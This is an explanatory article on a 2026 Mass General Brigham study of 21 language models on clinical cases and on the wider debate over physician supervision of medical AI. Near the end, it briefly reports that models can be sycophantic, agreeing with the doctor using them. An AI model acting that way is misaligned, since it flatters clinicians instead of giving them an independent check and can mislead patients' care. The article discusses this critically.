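# The 2026 Mass General Brigham call for physician supervision of AI chatbots in medicine

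## What the researchers recommended in April 2026

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Companies offer them to the public as chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them many medical questions. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Hospitals, regulators and the companies must now decide whether an LLM may advise a patient, or act on a patient's care, without a doctor checking its output.

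On April 13, 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a nonprofit hospital and research network in Boston, concluded that current LLMs "cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making." Their paper, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), appeared in JAMA Network Open, an open-access medical journal. They tested 21 models on written patient cases. The models mostly named the right disease once they had every test result, but mostly failed to give the full list of candidate diseases at the start. Arya Rao, the lead author, is an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School. Marc Succi, the senior author and a physician who directs the hospital network's innovation center, the MESH Incubator, did most of the explaining to the press.

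### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

The recommendation focuses on one early stage of a doctor's work. In *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, a Healthcare Innovation interview about the study, Succi illustrated this stage with a patient who comes to the emergency department short of breath. The doctor may know little more than the patient's age and sex.

The doctor first takes a history, asking when the symptoms started, whether it hurts to breathe in, whether the ankles are swollen and whether the patient took a long flight last week. After listening to the chest and measuring pulse and oxygen, the doctor draws up the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms before tests narrow it. Succi said there are one to five plausible diagnoses at this point. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning,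 study finds*, he named two of them, heart failure and asthma, because they can produce similar symptoms. Pneumonia, a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung) would usually be on the list too.

Different tests identify each of these conditions. For heart failure, the doctor orders a blood test for natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases, and then an ultrasound scan of the heart. For asthma, the patient blows into a measuring device before and after inhaling a drug that opens the airways, and a marked improvement in airflow indicates the disease. A chest X-ray shows the patch of infected lung in pneumonia. An electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, help confirm or rule out a heart attack. To find a clot in the lung, the doctor needs a CT scan with dye in the blood vessels.

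The doctor orders tests based on the list and may never test for a condition that isn't on it. A chest X-ray often looks close to normal in a patient with a pulmonary embolism. A doctor who had considered only pneumonia could see a clear X-ray, send the patient home and miss a clot that can kill within hours. A list that is too long also does harm, because giving every breathless patient a CT scan takes time and money and exposes people to unnecessary radiation.

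The doctor uses the results to make the final diagnosis, which determines the treatment: drugs that drain fluid for heart failure, inhalers for asthma, antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, blood thinners for a clot. In practice the steps overlap. A patient struggling for air gets oxygen before anyone has listed the possible causes, and a doctor who gets an unexpected result goes back to the patient's history. Succi calls the early stage, when the information is weak and scattered, "the art of medicine," and he thinks the models fall short there.

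### The wording of the call

Supervision here means that a doctor reviews the AI's output and is responsible for the decision, an arrangement called a "human in the loop." Use is unsupervised when the output reaches the patient or takes effect before any clinician has looked at it.

The researchers worded their recommendation in several ways that do not quite match. In Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Succi said that off-the-shelf models are "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment" and still require a human in the loop. This is the version that news coverage repeated. Iraola Iribarren (2026) quoted it for a general audience in *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, and Fierce Healthcare repeated it in the trade press in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

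The paper's recommendation is narrower. Rao and colleagues wrote that the most responsible role for LLMs today is "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks." This sets two conditions, supervision and low uncertainty, while Succi's much-quoted sentence sets only one. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a differential diagnosis of the breathless patient is supervising it, but the task is highly uncertain, so on a strict reading the doctor should not ask. Succi was less strict when he told TechTarget that models should not suggest tests or diagnoses without physician oversight. This implies that they may do so with oversight, though he added that clinicians cannot rely on them when the data are incomplete.

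The researchers also mix up uncertainty and risk. Succi described the jobs he was happy to hand over, such as note-taking, documentation and billing, as low-risk, but the paper's criterion is low uncertainty. Choosing a blood thinner once a scan has shown a clot may involve little uncertainty but a good deal of risk, and the researchers did not say where a task like that belongs.

The call is also limited to "current", "off-the-shelf" models. "Off-the-shelf" means a general-purpose model as sold, with no added medical search, patient records or tools. "Current" means models that companies released in 2024 and 2025. Within ten days of publication, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) noted that developers had updated many of them. OpenAI has since reported on the health performance of a later model, GPT‑5.5 Instant.

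Succi would still recommend supervision if the models had scored better, because part of his case does not depend on the test. When Healthcare Innovation asked what would follow if the models had been great at differential diagnosis, he replied that regulation and liability would still be unsolved. He said that planes can more or less fly themselves, but he still would not board one without a pilot. He thought the technology might be ready in five to 20 years and that widespread use would take decades.

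### Three settings

The same words ask for different things depending on who is using the model.

Suppose first that the breathless patient is at home and types the symptoms into a chatbot. Nobody listens to the chest or orders a scan, and if the chatbot suggests only asthma, the patient has no easy way to know that a clot was also possible. Succi worried about patients in this position because a model can be, as he put it, "confidently wrong." A recommendation of physician supervision cannot apply here because there is no physician, so it becomes advice to the patient. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner who had no part in the study, advised people to use the technology with caution and always consult a professional about any health problem.

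The same patient might instead see an emergency department doctor who consults a model. The doctor enters the findings, reads the response and decides which tests to order. One product for this is OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare, which Buntz (2026) mentioned in *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools*, a week after OpenAI announced it. Supervision is normal in this setting, and its quality depends on whether the doctor weighs the model's list against their own or simply accepts it.

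In the third setting, a health system lets the model act. Software might order the CT scan or tell the patient to stay home before any clinician has seen the case. Succi's objection to unsupervised deployment applies directly here, but it can be hard to tell whether a use falls into this setting. In *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, Anthropic offers its model to care teams for sorting patients' messages by urgency. This does little more than save time if a nurse reads every message within the hour. But if a message near the bottom waits two days, the model has in effect set that patient's priority without a clinician's review.

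### The 2023 study

The group had run a similar test on a single chatbot three years earlier. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used all 36 clinical vignettes (written patient cases) then available in the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference. They pasted each vignette piece by piece into the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Each vignette had its own session, so that the chatbot could draw on the earlier parts of the case. Three people ran every vignette separately, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and two scorers marked the output against the manual. The researchers excluded questions that depended on an image, which ChatGPT could not then read.

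The manual's questions are of the "select all that apply" type, such as which conditions can't yet be ruled out or which tests to order. ChatGPT earned a point for every correct decision, so a partly right answer got partial credit. It scored 71.7% overall, doing best on final diagnosis (76.9%) and worst on differential diagnosis (60.3%). In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 16 percentage points lower than on general medical knowledge. The model explained only 8.3% of the variation in accuracy, so question type accounted for little of it. Scores on individual cases ranged from 83.8% for a case of testicular cancer to 55.9% for a woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor of the adrenal gland. ChatGPT refused to give a diagnosis on some questions, and its medication errors tended to be in the dose.

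The group acknowledged a weakness in the design. Of the 36 vignettes, 34 were online before ChatGPT's training cutoff, so the model may have seen the answers. In 2023, Rao and colleagues considered this immaterial because, in their view, the manual represents the standard of care and agreement with it is desirable however it comes about. That is reasonable for judging a reference tool, but less reassuring if the aim is to find out how the model would handle a patient whose case nobody has written up.

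The tone in 2023 was a good deal warmer. In Mass General Brigham's *ChatGPT Shows 'Impressive' Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, Succi estimated that ChatGPT performed at the level of someone fresh out of medical school, while conceding that no real benchmark existed. He also called differential diagnosis "the meat and potatoes of medicine" and said that this was where physicians add the most value. The release presented LLMs as a tool to augment doctors and asked for more research and regulatory guidance before hospitals brought them into care. The advice of 2026 was therefore not new in substance, though the emphasis had moved from what the chatbot could do to what it could not. (Readers should not set the 60% of 2023 beside the failure rate of more than 80% that made headlines in 2026, since the later figure gives no credit for a partly correct list.)

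Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he went back to the question to see whether the models had become better or worse, and because he was hearing more talk than in previous years of AI replacing doctors. He had expected the newer models to be better at differential diagnosis than they were.

### The products the researchers had in view

By then AI companies were also marketing directly to patients. Rao and colleagues cautioned against "vendor claims" that general-purpose models are ready for patient-facing clinical use, and cited three launches alongside that warning.

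The earliest was GPT-5. In *Introducing GPT‑5*, published on August 7, 2025, OpenAI called it "our best model yet for health-related questions" and said it acts like a thought partner that flags possible concerns and asks its own questions. ChatGPT Health followed on January 7, 2026. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, get help with recent test results and prepare for appointments. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare four days later, and Kahn (2026) described it as a major push into the field. Most of its tools serve hospitals and insurers, for example by checking a treatment request against coverage rules, but paying subscribers in the United States can also link their own lab results and health records to Claude.

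None of the companies claimed in these announcements that its product can diagnose a patient without a doctor. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "does not replace a medical professional," a caveat Fortune (2025) repeated. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Anthropic said that Claude is designed to acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to healthcare professionals. Taken literally, the warning is against a claim the companies did not make. It applies more strongly to the uses they described. OpenAI invited people to use GPT-5 to "weigh options as you make decisions," which is hard to distinguish from clinical advice when someone is deciding whether to wait until Monday to see a doctor about breathlessness.

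The evidence also applies more directly to some of the three targets than to others. The researchers tested GPT-5 itself and Claude 4.5 Opus, the newest Claude model when Anthropic launched its healthcare tools. They did not test ChatGPT Health or Claude for Healthcare, which both came out after the analysis ended in December 2025 and add records and connections that an off-the-shelf model lacks.

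The two sides also disagree about what counts as good evidence. OpenAI supported its claims with HealthBench, its own set of health conversations for testing models. Rao and colleagues objected that benchmarks of this kind use LLMs to generate both the cases and the scoring rubrics, which makes it doubtful that they are realistic or measure the right thing. But OpenAI says that physicians wrote the rubrics.

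Anthropic's stated policy on supervision comes close to what the researchers asked for. A spokesperson told reporters, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the company classes medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision. A hospital can assign someone to do that, but a subscriber reading an explanation of their own blood test at home has to find a professional themselves.

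## How the study tested 21 models and what it found

The evidence for the April 2026 recommendation comes from a larger version of the 2023 test. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models: six each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, five from Anthropic, and two each from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from xAI, which makes Grok. They gave the same test to older and newer models from the same company, ranging from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus and from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the results also give some idea of progress over time.

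### Cases, prompts and marking

The 29 cases came from the January 2025 update of the MSD Manual's professional edition. Independent clinical experts write these cases, which go through peer review before publication. The questions fall into five types: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management (how to treat the patient) and miscellaneous. In 2023 Rao and colleagues described the miscellaneous questions as tests of medical knowledge that relate to the case but not necessarily to the patient in it.

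For most models, the researchers used an API, an interface through which a program sends text to a model. Each request contained a message defining the clinical task, everything the model had already received about the patient, and all of the model's earlier answers. For three OpenAI models (o1, o1-Pro and o3-Mini), they typed the case into a single web chat, which kept the history automatically. They switched off web search and retrieval for every model and otherwise kept the default settings. They left optional reasoning modes off because they wanted to assess the base models.

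They again ran every case three times on every model, which produced 16,254 responses. That is 258 per model per run, or about nine questions per case.

Mass General Brigham explained that the models received the next batch of information even when they had failed at the differential diagnosis. Unlike in a hospital, a model received the right test results no matter which diagnoses it had left off its list. Its wrong answer stayed in the conversation, however, and could influence its later answers.

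Nine medical students marked the responses, with one student marking each. They used a fixed rubric to match the model's free text to the manual's answer options, and gave full credit only if the response included every correct option and no incorrect one. Different students usually marked the three runs of a case. This is a lighter check than the double scoring of 2023. Manso García, the general practitioner who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thought that using student markers made the results somewhat subjective. How much this matters depends on how the models phrased their answers. A student doesn't need to use judgment if the model lists a condition by name, but needs some if it writes "a problem with one of the heart valves" and the option is a particular valve disease.

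It is not entirely clear whether the models were given the answer options. The researchers wrote that they posed the questions "exactly as presented in the MSD Manual," where the options are part of the question. But they also used a rubric to turn free text into options, and there would be little need for one if the models were picking from a list. The difference matters because picking the right conditions from a list is easier than naming them unprompted.

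The study scored the models on two measures. Raw accuracy is the average proportion correct per question across the three runs. The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not get fully right. The headline figure of 80% is a failure rate.

### One case, step by step

The cases in the MSD Manual (called the Merck Manual in the United States and Canada) are free to read online. One of them, *Exertional Dyspnea in a 76 YO Man*, involves a breathless patient much like the one Succi described. The main text of the 2026 paper does not list the 29 cases, so this one may not have been among them, but it follows the format the researchers described.

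The man is on dialysis for kidney failure. Over six months he has become short of breath when he exerts himself, and he now has to stop halfway up the stairs to his bedroom. He sometimes feels mild pressure in his chest, and his legs have swollen. He has no trouble breathing at rest or lying flat, and no palpitations, fainting, cough or fever. The Merck Manual then reviews his symptoms organ by organ, adding that he feels tired and has not missed a dialysis session. Finally, it lists his medical history: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, five drugs with their doses, a knee replacement, his parents' illnesses, and no history of smoking.

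A full physical examination follows. His lungs are clear. The pulse in his neck arteries rises late, and his second heart sound is faint. A murmur swells and fades as the heart contracts, loudest to the upper right of the breastbone and audible in the neck. These are textbook signs of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the manual's notes on the case, this kind of murmur is characteristic of the disease, and breathlessness on exertion is one of its three classic symptoms.

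The differential question appears only at this point. The Merck Manual asks which "common and/or dangerous" diagnoses the history and examination cannot exclude, and allows more than one answer. A model with sound cardiology knowledge should already have aortic stenosis on its list. The hard part is deciding what else to include, for example whether narrowed coronary arteries could also explain chest pressure in a man with diabetes.

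At this point the model has everything a doctor would have after a careful interview and examination, except the test results. The same is true of a second case, the Merck Manual's *Shortness of breath in a 68 y/o man*, and in 2023 Rao and colleagues wrote that answers to differential questions rely solely on the history, the review of symptoms and the examination. The doctor in Succi's example, by contrast, knows little more than the patient's age and sex. The hospital's press release said researchers began with "basics like a patient's age, gender and symptoms" and added examination findings and laboratory results later. That order is correct, but in these cases the request for a differential diagnosis comes only after the examination findings. The models also did not have to decide what to ask the patient, because the experts who wrote the case had already decided that.

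In the Merck Manual case *Exertional Dyspnea in a 76 YO Man*, the question after the differential diagnosis is which tests to order, and more than one answer is again allowed. The model receives the results whichever tests it chose. They include blood tests, a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound report with measurements and the words "Severe calcific aortic stenosis". The model must then select the single most likely diagnosis. For the treatment question, it is told that severe aortic stenosis has been confirmed and asked how to manage it.

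Succi told Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, that LLMs can be effective "when it's an open book test with all the data." In this case, a model can get the final diagnosis right by reading the ultrasound report. Some cases require more, such as that of the 68-year-old man, where the model receives three rounds of test results and answers a diagnosis question after each, although the first of those questions also allows only one option.

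A differential question requires a complete set of possible diagnoses, while a final-diagnosis question requires only one and gives the model more information. When models do better on the final diagnosis, both the extra information and the simpler question may contribute, and comparing the two averages can't separate their effects.

### Accuracy by type of question

Across all questions, raw accuracy ranged from 0.81 for the weakest models to 0.90 for the strongest. Accuracy varied more between question types than between models. Rao and colleagues estimated the differences between question types with a regression, a statistical model that separates the contributions of several factors, and allowed for some questions being harder than others for every model. Diagnostic testing appears to be the baseline, since it is the only type without its own coefficient. Compared with the baseline, accuracy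 was 0.13 higher on final diagnosis, 0.08 higher on miscellaneous questions, 0.05 higher on management, and 0.08 lower on differential diagnosis.

The gap between differential and final diagnosis was about 21 percentage points. An article on the health website Peter Attia MD estimated from the paper's charts that accuracy was around 75% for differential diagnosis and 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management. ChatGPT's 2023 scores were lower on both types of diagnosis and about 17 points apart. The newer models seem to have improved on both without narrowing the gap, though the cases and marking were different. The gap between differential diagnosis and other tasks also varied. Claude 4.5 Opus was only five points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on testing.

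The patient's age and sex made no significant difference in the regression. Failure rates were highest for young adult and middle-aged patients, especially on differential diagnosis and management, and lower for children except on differential diagnosis. With only 29 cases spread over several age groups, a couple of hard cases could produce a pattern like this, and the regression gives no reason to look for another explanation. Some cases were hard for models from every company, which the researchers took as a sign of broad limitations in reasoning. But good models would also tend to miss the same questions if the manual's answers for those cases were debatable.

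The results on images are harder to interpret. Eighteen of the models could read images such as X-rays, CT scans and electrocardiograms. Seven of them were significantly more accurate on questions with an image than on text-only questions, by between 6 and 10 points, while the other eleven showed no significant difference. (Rao and colleagues give the difference for GPT-4.5 as 0.10 and then call it "nearly a 5-point increase.") According to the press release, most of the models improved when they received laboratory results and imaging in addition to text, but in the paper Rao and colleagues described the gains more cautiously, as limited and inconsistent.

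The researchers compared questions that had images with different questions that didn't, rather than giving a model the same question with and without its picture, so neither description quite fits the comparison. Images such as scans tend to arrive with the test results, late in a case, when the questions are easier anyway. A model could therefore do better on the image questions without getting anything from the images.

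### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also wanted a single number that would fall if a model was good at one stage of a case and bad at another. They plotted each model's accuracy on a radar chart with five axes, one for each question type, spaced at equal angles around a center. Straight lines join the five points into a shape. The PrIME-LLM score, short for Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, is the area of that shape divided by the area for a model with 100% accuracy on every axis.

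The paper gives this definition in words, but the formula follows from it. Lines from the center to the five points cut the shape into five triangles, the same step that *A theory of best choice selection through objective arguments* (2024) uses for charts of this kind. Two sides of each triangle are neighboring accuracies, say a and b, and the angle between them is 72 degrees, so the area is ½ab sin 72°. For a perfect model each triangle has an area of ½ sin 72°. Dividing one total by the other cancels the ½ sin 72° and leaves

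PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

where a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in their order around the chart. The score is one fifth of the sum of the products of adjacent accuracies. If all five accuracies are equal, it is simply that accuracy squared. A model that gets 0.9 on everything scores 0.81, and anyone who reads the 0.81 as a percentage of correct answers will think the model worse than it is.

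A model that is perfect on four question types and gets half marks on the fifth also has an average accuracy of 0.9. Three of its five products are 1 and two are 0.5, which add up to 4, so its score is 0.80. This model does badly at one stage of a patient's care, yet it scores just 0.01 below the model with no weak stage.

The reason is easier to see if each accuracy is written as the average plus or minus a deviation. The score then equals the average squared, plus the mean of the products of neighboring deviations. Imbalance affects the score only through the second term, which is usually small because the product of two small fractions is much smaller than either one. The second term can also be positive. The table shows four models with the same average.

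| Accuracies in order around the chart | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.800 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.8125 |
| 1, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 1 | 0.90 | 0.800 |

The third model is uneven but scores higher than the perfectly even one because its two weak areas are on adjacent axes. The fourth has the same five accuracies as the third and scores lower only because the axes are in a different order.

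Statisticians know that the area of a radar chart's shape depends on the order of its axes. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, a 2025 paper on anonymized data, lists this as a key limitation and describes a variant with extra axes in which a measure's position doesn't affect its contribution to the area. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* notes that J axes can be arranged in (J − 1)!/2 different orders, or 12 for five axes. In *The Shape of Relations to Come*, a paper on human behavior, the researchers acknowledged that they deliberately put two measures on opposite sides of a chart to make its shape more symmetrical.

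A rough check using the regression results suggests that the order of the axes and the imbalance between question types have little effect on the PrIME-LLM score in this study. If a model gets 0.80 on testing, the coefficients imply 0.72 on differential diagnosis, 0.93 on final diagnosis, 0.85 on management and 0.88 on miscellaneous questions. The average is 0.836, and its square is 0.699. The PrIME-LLM score is 0.698 with the axes in the order in which the paper lists the question types, and it ranges from 0.695 to 0.700 across the 12 possible orders. For the typical pattern of strengths and weaknesses in these models, the score in the paper's order is therefore within about a thousandth of the squared average, and it would hardly change if the shortfall on differential diagnosis were spread evenly over all five types.

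The researchers wrote that raw accuracy "obscures important differences in multidimensional reasoning" that PrIME-LLM captures. This is hard to reconcile with the rank correlation of 0.98 between the two measures, which they reported in the same sentence. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the 21 models in exactly the same order, so 0.98 leaves almost no room for differences that one captures and the other misses.

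They also pointed to the wider spread of the new score, from 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for raw accuracy. Squaring any set of numbers in this range widens their spread. Near 0.85, a one-point difference in accuracy becomes about 1.7 points when squared, so a 9-point spread becomes roughly 15 points, close to the observed 14. Squaring also increases the random variation between runs by the same factor, so the models are no easier to tell apart.

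The Peter Attia MD article repeated the claim that a gap in one domain lowers the PrIME-LLM score more than it lowers the average, using the example of a model that scores 50% in one domain and still averages 85%. If the other four accuracies are equal, this model's PrIME-LLM score is 0.715, less than 0.01 below the 0.7225 of a model that scores 85% in every domain.

The score improves on raw accuracy in one way, by giving the five question types equal weight. Raw accuracy counts every question equally, and a case like that of the 76-year-old man has only one differential question among several others. This difference probably explains why the reported scores are slightly lower than the squares of the raw accuracies. But a plain average of the five accuracies would also weight the types equally and would be easier to read. Oddly, equal weighting also makes the miscellaneous questions count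 as much as the differential diagnosis, even though the group wrote in 2023 that these questions assess general knowledge and "not necessarily active clinical reasoning."

These properties matter more because Succi proposed in the press release that AI developers and hospital leaders could use the score to benchmark new models. Manso García welcomed the score as innovative but cautioned that it is recent and not yet widely validated. A hospital choosing a model for its emergency department would learn more from the five separate accuracies than from the score. The finding that models are weakest on differential diagnosis comes from those accuracies and the failure rates, so it does not depend on the score.

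### Differences between models

The six models in the leading group were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and xAI's Grok 4. Many of the differences among them were not statistically significant. Grok 4 scored 0.78, and the press release gave the same figure for GPT-5.

Rao and colleagues contradicted themselves about which model was worst. In the abstract they named Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has the lowest score they quote, 0.64, but in the results section they wrote that Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest PrIME-LLM scores. The two were probably close to a tie, since they also described Haiku as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Flash and a few other early models.

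Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4o, Grok 4 outperformed Grok 3, and the Gemini 3.0 models outperformed the 1.5 and 2.0 series. Differences between the companies' averages were not significant, and the researchers warned against using these differences to choose a model.

The scores barely changed from run to run. Grok 4's ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79. But all three runs used the same 29 cases, so these small differences show only how consistently a model answers those cases. Its scores would likely vary a good deal more across different sets of 29 cases.

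The biggest contrast was between reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and the rest. The 11 reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM and the 10 others averaged 0.67. At 2.6 standard deviations, this is a very large difference by the usual statistical standards. (The paper gives the 95% confidence interval for the second group as 0.67 to 0.70, with the average at its lower edge, which looks like a reporting error.) The difference in accuracy is smaller. Taking square roots to convert the scores to accuracy gives about 0.87 and 0.82, a gap of roughly five percentage points. The regression on individual questions, which also accounted for question type, age and sex, put the reasoning models' advantage at four points.

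Reasoning may not be the cause of the reasoning group's higher scores. The researchers treated each model's three runs as separate scores, which makes the comparison of 33 scores with 30 look more precise than a comparison of 11 models with 10. The reasoning group also included most of the newest models, and newer models generally did better. GPT-4.5 finished among the leaders even though it was not in that group. Because the researchers left optional reasoning modes off, some models in the reasoning group may have answered without using reasoning. Rao and colleagues called the gains "modest but significant" and noted that the models were still weak at differential diagnosis.

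## Four views on when AI needs a doctor's supervision

To decide who should check an AI model's output, a hospital or regulator needs to know the model's score on written cases, but also how doctors would have done on the same cases, what a patient would do without the chatbot, and how carefully a busy doctor reads what the AI has written. Doctors, researchers, companies and officials make different assumptions about the last three and have arrived at four positions.

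### Succi and Rao: supervised work on low-uncertainty tasks

Succi and Rao start from the premise that the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, guides which tests are ordered, so an error in it can harm the patient even if the final diagnosis is correct. Succi told Hall that someone who reaches the right answer through the wrong list may have ordered 20 extra tests and delayed care. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he gave the example of a stroke patient who loses an hour while the model works through conditions that should not have been on the list.

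Rao and colleagues' next premise is that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers." A doctor who suspects asthma in the breathless patient still considers a clot until something rules it out. A model that has settled on asthma recommends an inhaler without considering a clot, in the same confident tone it would use if asthma were the right diagnosis.

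They conclude that a doctor should check the output and that, even then, models should only do work that involves little uncertainty. Succi told Medical Economics that, besides note-taking and billing, he was comfortable using AI to summarize and to explain things to patients in plain language. Mistakes there may cost money, he said, "but a patient does not suffer." He considered clinical decision support, replies to patients' messages, lab orders and medication renewals higher-risk. The boundary is less clear than he suggests, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can hurt someone. Succi also told Hall that sorting radiologists' worklists is low-risk, although the order determines whose scan a doctor reads first.

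The evidence that models settle too early is weaker than the evidence that they score badly. The marking penalized missing and extra conditions alike, so the failure rate doesn't show whether a list was too short or too long. Succi's own examples of harm, the 20 extra tests and the delayed stroke patient, involve lists that were too long.

When Healthcare Innovation asked whether the models could get better at this stage, Succi said he believed the limit was inherent in the architecture of LLMs because they are "pattern predictors." An LLM learns from text to predict what comes next. Succi said LLMs need as much information as possible to predict a pattern, but are not very good at getting it. He compared the problem to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which he thinks developers can reduce but never eliminate.

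Succi's first claim here is that a predictor does badly when it has little information. Doctors do too, so the claim matters only if LLMs lose more accuracy than doctors do, and Rao and colleagues wrote that they had not designed their study to answer that. A predictor also doesn't have to give a single answer. A weather forecaster with incomplete data gives a 60% chance of rain, and a differential diagnosis includes several possible conditions. Succi's second claim, that LLMs are poor at gathering information, may well be true, but the study did not test it, because the models received the findings without having to ask for them.

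The gap between differential and final diagnosis persisted from 2023 to 2026 and across five companies, which suggests that the problem is hard but does not show that the architecture is the cause. Succi also forecasts that the technology may get there in five to 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent limit unless he expects something other than an LLM to do it.

His comparison with airline pilots helps to explain why he expects widespread use to take decades, much longer than developing the technology. Passengers want someone on board who can deal with the unexpected and is responsible for them, and medicine has not settled who is responsible when an AI makes a mistake.

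The comparison also shows how much Succi expects of supervision. Pilots train to take over from the autopilot, and they are in the cockpit when something goes wrong. A doctor approving AI-written messages at the end of a long day is less well placed to step in. When Medical Economics asked how to keep such a review from becoming a formality, Succi replied, "I don't know that you can ensure it never happens." He thought it would depend on how much liability each doctor was willing to accept, and suggested that software that explained its output might make the work easier. He also told Healthcare Innovation that over-reliance on AI could erode even experienced physicians' skills within months. If he is right, doctors who rely too heavily on AI would become less able to check it.

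Succi's opponents dispute different premises. Manrai and Rodman dispute that models fall short of doctors when information is scarce. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions with AI, disputes that renewals belong in the higher-risk group. People concerned mainly with access to care dispute the comparison between doctors and pilots, because a passenger can refuse to board a plane without a pilot, but a sick person without a doctor still needs care.

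### Manrai and Rodman: trials of AI working with clinicians

Arjun Manrai studies biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, and Adam Rodman is a physician who directs an AI program at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Seventeen days after the Mass General Brigham paper, their group published a study in *Science* with a much more favorable result. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in a series of experiments.

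One experiment tested the model on 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and a correct, very close or potentially helpful one in 97.9%. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The researchers also tested the model on real emergency department records. Its lead over two doctors was widest at triage, when the least was known about the patient.

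Brodeur and colleagues argued that if models have passed most of the written tests used to judge clinical reasoning, more written tests will not reveal much. Diagnostic errors, delays and lack of access already harm patients, so patients lose out when a useful tool goes unused. But a high score for a model working alone doesn't show what happens to patients when doctors use it. The researchers therefore called for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time they enter the study.

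A hospital could run such a trial with breathless patients by randomly choosing whether the emergency doctor sees the model's list, then counting missed clots, unnecessary CT scans and hours until treatment. Succi worries about these harms, and neither group's written cases measure them directly.

Manrai and Rodman do not conclude that hospitals can drop supervision. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Rodman objected to "AI doctor companies" that want to cut doctors out or minimize supervision, and said the results did not support that. He suggested using AI to scan health records for diagnoses that doctors may have missed and to give second opinions. He expects some tasks to be done best by humans, some by AI, and some by both together, but he does not claim to know which. Manrai added that models can be sycophantic, meaning that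 they tend to agree with the user. A second opinion from a model that simply agrees with the doctor would be of little use.

Both groups would keep a doctor involved today. Succi and Rao recommend supervision because they think the models reason badly. Manrai and Rodman want to find out by experiment how doctors and models should share the work, which could show that some tasks need less supervision, or none.

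Naming the right disease would not convince Succi that a model matches doctors. "The key issue," he told TechTarget, is whether it "reasons reliably with uncertain data." The two groups also scored the lists of possible diagnoses differently. Suppose a breathless patient has a clot and the model lists a clot, pneumonia and a heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues would count that as a success because the list includes the true diagnosis, but Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure if the answer key also included heart failure. Both groups tested o1 models, so a difference in the technology can't explain most of the disagreement.

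Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that doctors and models worked only from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how distressed a patient is. They also noted that clinicians had tidied up many of the cases beforehand, which may have inflated the models' scores. In one experiment, the model's list at triage included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than the physicians' result. This part of the study is the most relevant to Succi's concern, and it showed the least clear advantage for the model.

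David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, was not involved in the research. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, he called the technology "possibly ready for prime time" and said the open question was how to bring it into clinical work in ways that improve care.

Researchers have started on the prospective work. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians followed each conversation live. No conversation met the study's safety criteria for stopping, but the physicians stepped in to correct or add something in up to six. Google's parent company funded the study, which involved a single hospital and did not compare the chatbot with anything else. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as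 high as about 3%, which would affect many patients if hospitals used the chatbot widely.

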